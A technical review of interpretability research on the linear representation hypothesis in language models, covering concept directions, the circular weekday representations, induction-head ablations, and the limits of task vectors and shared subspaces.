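Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, formalize the version of the hypothesis in which each concept has a single direction. They start from three informal ideas. A concept might be a line along which differences such as "queen" minus "king" and "woman" minus "man" all point, something a linear probe can measure, or something one can change by adding a vector. They call the first idea the subspace version, but their subspaces have only one dimension, so it isn't a claim about larger subspaces, such as one with 50 dimensions.

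Their definitions apply to the model's final step. If $\lambda(x)$ is the final vector for the text $x$ and $\gamma(y)$ is the output vector for the word $y$, then

$$P(y \mid x) \propto \exp\big(\lambda(x)^\top \gamma(y)\big).$$

A binary concept $W$, such as male versus female, has counterfactual pairs of words $Y(0)$ and $Y(1)$ that differ only in that concept, such as "king" and "queen". Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary freely without changing the other. For example, gender and language (English versus French) are causally separable because every combination is possible: "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine".

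On the output side, a vector $\bar\gamma_W$ represents $W$ if, for every counterfactual pair,

$$\gamma(Y(1)) - \gamma(Y(0)) = \alpha\, \bar\gamma_W, \qquad \alpha > 0,$$

where $\alpha$ can differ from pair to pair. On the input side, a vector $\bar\lambda_W$ represents $W$ if $\lambda_1 - \lambda_0$ is a positive multiple of it for every two contexts that meet two conditions. The second context must make $W = 1$ more likely, and the change must not affect any causally separable concept. "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England," are meant to be such a pair.

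The link to probing takes one step. If the next word must be either "king" or "queen", the log-odds of "queen" are $\lambda^\top(\gamma(Y(1)) - \gamma(Y(0)))$, which by definition equal $\alpha\, \lambda^\top \bar\gamma_W$. A linear probe along $\bar\gamma_W$ therefore measures the concept. For steering, Park and colleagues prove that

$$\bar\lambda_W^\top \bar\gamma_W > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \bar\lambda_W^\top \bar\gamma_Z = 0$$

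for every causally separable concept $Z$. Adding $\bar\lambda_W$ to the final vector therefore makes "queen" more likely relative to "king", but leaves the odds of "roi" against "king" unchanged.

*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by some of the same researchers, extends the definitions to concepts without a natural opposite, such as whether the output is about an animal. But Lee and colleagues point out that the theory still covers only the last layer, where the model takes a dot product with the output vectors. Heads exchange information in earlier layers, where the evidence for the hypothesis is experimental.

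### Reading, writing and the choice of coordinates

In these definitions, each concept has one vector for measuring it and another for changing it, and the two need not be parallel. They correspond to the read and write directions of attention heads. Park and colleagues show that training doesn't determine the angles between such vectors. One can replace every $\gamma$ with $A\gamma$ and every $\lambda$ with $A^{-\top}\lambda$, for any invertible matrix $A$, and get the same probabilities, because

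$$(A^{-\top}\lambda)^\top (A\gamma) = \lambda^\top \gamma.$$

They propose measuring angles with a different inner product, $\gamma^\top \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1} \gamma'$, where the covariance is taken over the whole vocabulary. It should make causally separable concepts perpendicular and the two vectors for each concept coincide. Experiments with LLaMA-2 7B support this, but Lee and colleagues cite a later finding that even random concepts are nearly perpendicular in a space with so many dimensions, which weakens the evidence.

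*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) argues that every claim about representations should specify which changes of coordinates leave it unchanged. If the stream vector $h$ becomes $Ah$, a steering vector $v$ becomes $Av$, but a probe $w$ becomes $A^{-\top}w$. Comparing a steering vector directly with a probe therefore requires choosing an inner product.

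The ideal bridge equation makes this kind of comparison because it equates what earlier heads write with what later heads read. Suppose both subspaces are the line through $(1, 1)$, and we double the first coordinate of the stream while adjusting the weights to compensate. The write direction becomes $(2, 1)$ and the read direction becomes $(1, 2)$. Their squared cosine falls from 1 to 0.64, although the same signal passes between the heads. But two heads that write to the same subspace still do so after any invertible change of coordinates. The claim that writers share a subspace, or that readers do, is therefore more robust than the claim that the write and read subspaces are equal.

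Rotations preserve the equation, and layer normalisation gives some reason to consider only rotations. Once we fold its learned weights into the reader, layer normalisation only divides the vector by its Euclidean length, which rotations leave unchanged.

### One subspace per concept

The simplest formula for the hypothesis, which *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) sets out, is $h = \sum_i \mathrm{emb}(C_i)$, with one vector for each concept present. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, allow each concept several dimensions:

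$$h = \sum_i V_i f_i,$$

where the columns of $V_i$ span the subspace for feature $i$ and $f_i$ is a point in it. Different features have nearly perpendicular subspaces.

This is only interesting if some features need more than one dimension. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if rotating and shifting its coordinates can split it into statistically independent parts, such as latitude and longitude, or into parts that are never active together, such as different breeds of dog. Otherwise, the feature is irreducible. Real data never meet these conditions exactly, so the researchers measure how close a feature comes.

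To find candidates, they clustered similar directions in the dictionaries of sparse autoencoders and looked at the activations within each cluster. In GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, the days of the week and the months each lay in order around a circle. No single direction preserves this arrangement. For example, projecting the circle of days onto the axis through Monday makes Tuesday coincide with Sunday, Wednesday with Saturday, and Thursday with Friday.

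They then tested whether models compute with the circle, using prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. GPT-2 answered only 8, about as many as guessing would get, although it has a circle too. Finding a circle in a model's activations therefore doesn't show that the model can use it for this task. For the two larger models, the researchers moved the day's point to another day's position on the circle and replaced the rest of the vector with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector with one from a prompt about the other day.

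The plane seems to persist across at least a few layers of Mistral. A probe fitted to the autoencoder's plane at layer 8 also worked at layer 6, where the intervention made the new answer beat the original by an average of 2.32 logits (the scores that the model converts into probabilities). A probe fitted directly to layer 8 activations had almost no effect at layer 6. Engels and colleagues don't identify which heads write to the plane or read from it.

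Later work suggests that the circle contains seven separate states with nothing meaningful in between. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, moved activations in layer 2 of Llama-3.1-8B around the circle at constant speed. The model's output hardly changed near each day but changed quickly between days. The regions of low sensitivity extended inwards and outwards from each day, like spokes. Part of the pattern came from the scores for the weekday words, but a weaker version remained when the researchers excluded those words.

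Engels and colleagues found that "very late on Monday" moves the representation of Monday towards Tuesday, as expected if the circle represents continuous time. Gupta and colleagues also found such shifts, but while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, explicit clock times moved the representation by at most 6.3 degrees, and phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as much. Moving a day's representation halfway to the next day's barely changed which hour the model predicted, but moving it off the circle, along the direction in which late and early times differ, changed the prediction by one to two hours.

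This partly restores support for the one-direction version, since each day has its own direction. But seven directions in a plane can't vary independently, and distinguishing the days still requires both dimensions.

### How rules differ from concepts

A model stores a concept, such as "plural" or "Monday", as a component of the vector at some position, where later parts of the model can use it. A rule is an operation the model applies to whatever content is present, such as continuing a passage the way it continued last time. Song and colleagues note that treating subspaces as units of meaning doesn't explain how models carry out rules on unfamiliar input. If the bridge hypothesis is right, the shared subspace holds only the content, such as the identity of the previous token, while the rule is in the weights that write, match and copy.

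A concept can have a linear representation even if heads share no subspace. Suppose three heads detect whether the subject of a sentence is plural, and each writes $s = 1$ for plural or $s = -1$ for singular along its own axis. The stream then contains $s\,(1, 1, 1)$. The difference between a plural and a singular subject always points along $(1, 1, 1)$, a probe in that direction recovers $s$, and adding a multiple of it can switch the subject between singular and plural. This satisfies all three informal versions of the one-direction claim. But the heads write along perpendicular lines, and a later head has to learn to respond to each of them separately.

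If each head is active in a different language, the differences no longer lie on one line. The probe still works, because $(1, 1, 1)$ has the same dot product with each axis, but no single direction represents the concept anymore. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that in practice a concept's direction can drift across layers or languages.

The weekday plane is an example of the opposite case. Suppose every head that passes on a day of the week writes it to this plane, and every head that uses the day reads it from there. The heads then share a two-dimensional subspace, although no single direction represents the day. The subspace version of the linear representation hypothesis still holds, but a search for one direction per concept would miss the channel.

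A successful linear probe is not evidence that heads share a subspace. A shared subspace is also not evidence that each concept inside it has its own direction, so the two hypotheses need separate tests.

### Removing induction heads

Song and colleagues examined whether models rely on induction heads to follow unfamiliar rules by setting the attention weights of the 50 heads with the highest induction scores to zero. They tested several models, mostly with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on two tasks. One was indirect object identification. In the other, the model had to classify a new object after seeing examples in the prompt, such as an object followed by "is" and one of the categories "sport", "plant" or "animal". Each task also had a version that replaced the names or category labels with arbitrary symbols, a substitution the models are unlikely to have seen in training.

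Removing the induction heads made little difference on the normal prompts, but on the prompts with symbols it lowered accuracy much more than removing 50 random heads did. In a related test on Pythia models of many sizes, removing more induction heads consistently lowered accuracy at repeating lowercase words in capitals.

Song and colleagues suggest that models solve normal prompts partly from memorised facts, so they need induction heads only when the symbols make those facts useless. This explanation is plausible for categories, since a model may have memorised that tennis is a sport. It is less plausible for names, because no memorised fact determines whether Mary or John received the drink. Alternatively, the other heads in the indirect object circuit, such as the duplicate-token heads, may be enough for ordinary names but less reliable on symbols.

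The researchers also tested mathematical reasoning on school-level word problems from GSM8K, with ten worked solutions in each prompt. To create a version with unfamiliar content, they made templates from 12 of the problems, replaced names and objects with symbols, and drew new numbers at random. The table shows accuracy after removing 50 heads from the smallest model and 250 from the others.

| Model | Problems | Intact model | Without induction heads | Without random heads |
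|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | Original | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Llama2-7B | Symbols | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Llama2-70B | Original | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Llama2-70B | Symbols | 0.87 | 0.10 | 0.76 |
| Llama3-70B | Original | 0.89 | 0.51 | 0.87 |
| Llama3-70B | Symbols | 0.96 | 0.51 | 0.94 |

The heads clearly matter, but the contrast between familiar and unfamiliar content mostly disappears. Llama2-70B lost nearly all its accuracy on the original problems too. Song and colleagues suggest this is because solving a problem step by step requires copying intermediate results from one step to the next. All three models also did better on the symbol version before any heads were removed, probably because its 12 templates are less varied than the full benchmark. Llama3-70B comes closest to the expected pattern, with an accuracy of 0.86 on the original problems and 0.61 on those with symbols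 after 150 induction heads were removed.

These experiments test the heads, not the subspace. Setting a head's attention to zero removes everything the head does, including the copying that comes after matching, and would do the same damage even if each induction head used its own separate subspace. The projection experiment on the bridge subspace is more relevant, and repeating it on the symbol version of GSM8K would show whether the same subspace matters there.

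It's also uncertain which kind of head caused the losses. Based on experiments that disabled heads of each kind, *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) reports that in-context learning depends mainly on function-vector heads, whose outputs convey which task the examples demonstrate. These heads overlap little with the strongest induction heads, but they have relatively high induction scores. Removing 50 of Llama2-7B's 1,024 heads by induction score may therefore also remove some function-vector heads. Removing only induction heads with low function-vector scores could separate the two effects.

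### An intermediate concept that works for different questions

*Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) traces a concept from the heads that compute it to the answer that depends on it. A typical prompt is "Toronto, Ottawa. Sydney, Canberra. Mumbai, New Delhi. Shanghai," and the answer is "Beijing". The country connects each city to its capital but never appears in the prompt. Other prompts start from universities or landmarks, or ask for telephone calling codes.

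If Gemma-2-27B works out the country as a separate step, its representation of the country should be usable for any of these questions. To test this, the researchers patched the output of heads 30 and 31 in layer 24 from a prompt asking for a university's calling code into one asking for a city's capital. If the university was in Switzerland, the model should then favour "Bern", which is the answer to neither prompt. In at least 73% of cases, this kind of combined answer rose into the model's top ten predictions, and in more than 40% it came first. Without the patch, it typically ranked in the hundreds or thousands.

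The pair's outputs also clustered by country, whatever the question. A separate set of heads, mostly in deeper layers, responded to whether the question was about a capital or a calling code. The same mechanism was weak and noisy in Gemma-2-2B, which was also much less accurate.

This is good evidence for a common format on the reading side, since components that produce capitals can use a vector computed for a question about calling codes. It's weaker evidence for a shared subspace, because the researchers replaced the heads' entire output and a single pair of heads did most of the writing. As with the inhibition heads, swapping in another head's output would test whether several heads write the country in the same way. (The paper calls the country a "bridge" concept, but it doesn't test the bridge subspace of Song and colleagues.)

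The experiment also distinguishes storing a concept from applying a rule to it. With only two examples in the prompt, the heads' outputs already differed noticeably by country, but patching them had little effect on the answer. With 20 examples, patching had a strong effect. The linear representation was therefore partly in place before the model used it for the task, which a probe alone could not have revealed.

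### Whether one vector can represent a rule

Research on task vectors tests more directly whether a rule has a linear representation. According to *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026), a function vector combines the activations of a small set of heads on prompts that demonstrate a task, while a task vector comes from the model's hidden state. When researchers insert either vector into a run on a prompt without examples, the model often performs the task.

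A function vector is a sum of head outputs, like $(1, 1, 1)$ in the example of plural subjects, so the fact that it works doesn't show that those heads share a direction. The same caution applies to *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), which identifies "symbolic induction heads" in abstract rule tasks and argues that one can think of their outputs as function vectors.

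The clearest linear representation of a family of rules comes from a very small, two-layer transformer in the paper on latent concept disentanglement. The researchers trained it to infer an offset $k$ from pairs such as "5, 9. 3, 7." and add it to a new number. They averaged the second attention layer's output for each offset, and more than 99.9% of the variance among these averages lay along one line, with the offsets in order. Moving along the line from one end to the other moved the model's answers through the offsets in between, unlike movement between weekdays. When they trained a model to continue points around circles of different radii, the vectors for the radii lay on a smooth curve, and two dimensions accounted for 94–97% of the variance.

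But the vector only sets a parameter here, and the layers that follow still do the addition. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) shows what a single vector can't do by itself. In the paper's simplified transformer, a task vector is a weighted sum of the examples and can only implement a map of rank one, $W = ab^\top$. Consider a task that includes both a mapping and its inverse, so that the model must turn $x$ into $y$ and $y$ back into $x$:

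$$a\,(b^\top x) = y, \qquad a\,(b^\top y) = x.$$

Both $x$ and $y$ must then be multiples of $a$, and the equations hold only if $y = x$ or $y = -x$. Swapping $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, for example, needs a matrix of rank two. Llama-7B showed a similar limit when the researchers used task vectors to change the case of letters. It produced the right letter but couldn't reliably choose between upper and lower case.

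*Rules Amortize, Pairings Don't* (2026) proves that fixed task representations face a rank limit on linguistic mappings of this kind, whether researchers extract them from activations or train them. It concludes that a fixed vector can replace examples that demonstrate a rule, but not examples that specify pairings. This makes sense if the vector selects a procedure already in the weights. No such procedure exists for arbitrary pairs, so the model has to look each one up in the prompt. Similarly, adding one direction could make a model copy without specifying what to copy.

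Reading a rule from a model's activations and steering the model with it can also give different results, even though Park and colleagues' theory links the two for concepts at the last layer. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) compares steering with function vectors to decoding with the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix to an intermediate vector to see which words it makes most likely. On the task of giving a word's first letter, the instruction-tuned Gemma-2 model scored 1.00 with the function vector but only 0.081 with the logit lens. On reversing a word's sentiment, it scored 0.36 with the function vector and 1.00 with the logit lens. The first-letter information may still be present despite the low logit-lens score, because the output matrix is only one possible probe. A trained nonlinear probe scored 0.912 on that task, against 0.346 for its control.

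Most of this evidence comes from simple tasks. According to the paper on negation, earlier research mainly used tasks that are easy to infer from examples and have one-token answers, so it's unclear how far the results extend to rules with several steps.

### Why a subspace doesn't determine its concepts

Even a perfect estimate of a shared subspace wouldn't identify the concepts inside it. If the columns of $V$ are an orthonormal basis for the subspace and $Q$ is any rotation within it, then

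$$(VQ)(VQ)^\top = VQQ^\top V^\top = VV^\top.$$

The "keep" and "remove" edits depend only on $VV^\top$, so they give the same results for every basis. For a 50-dimensional bridge, $Q$ has 1,225 independent angles, and the projection experiment gives no reason to prefer one choice of $Q$ over another.

The SVD returns particular directions, but pooling can mix concepts that different heads read. Suppose one head reads a concept along $(1, 0)$, and another reads a different concept along $(0.6, 0.8)$ with the same gain. The SVD of the pooled heads correctly finds the plane containing both concepts, but its leading direction is proportional to $(2, 1)$, halfway between them, and its second is proportional to $(1, -2)$. Singular vectors did match features in the toy model of Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, but that model had only one head.

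There may also be more concepts than dimensions. Weekdays have seven directions in a plane, and no basis of two vectors could list them all. Sparse autoencoders allow for this by fitting activations as $h = Wx$, where $W$ can have more columns than the stream has dimensions. Yao and colleagues point out that one can mix the columns of $W$ with any invertible matrix $B$ and undo the mixing in $x$:

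$$Wx = (WB)(B^{-1}x).$$

The reconstruction is the same, so choosing the directions requires another criterion. A sparsity penalty, which favours explanations with few active concepts, restricts $B$ to reordering the columns and reversing their signs. The resulting directions depend on the assumption that the model's concepts are sparse.

One could also start from the concepts. Counterfactual pairs like those of Park and colleagues give a difference vector for each concept, such as the change in the residual stream when "king" becomes "queen". One could project these differences onto the bridge subspace to find out which concepts it contains, then shift the stream along each one and check whether the induction heads match a different token.
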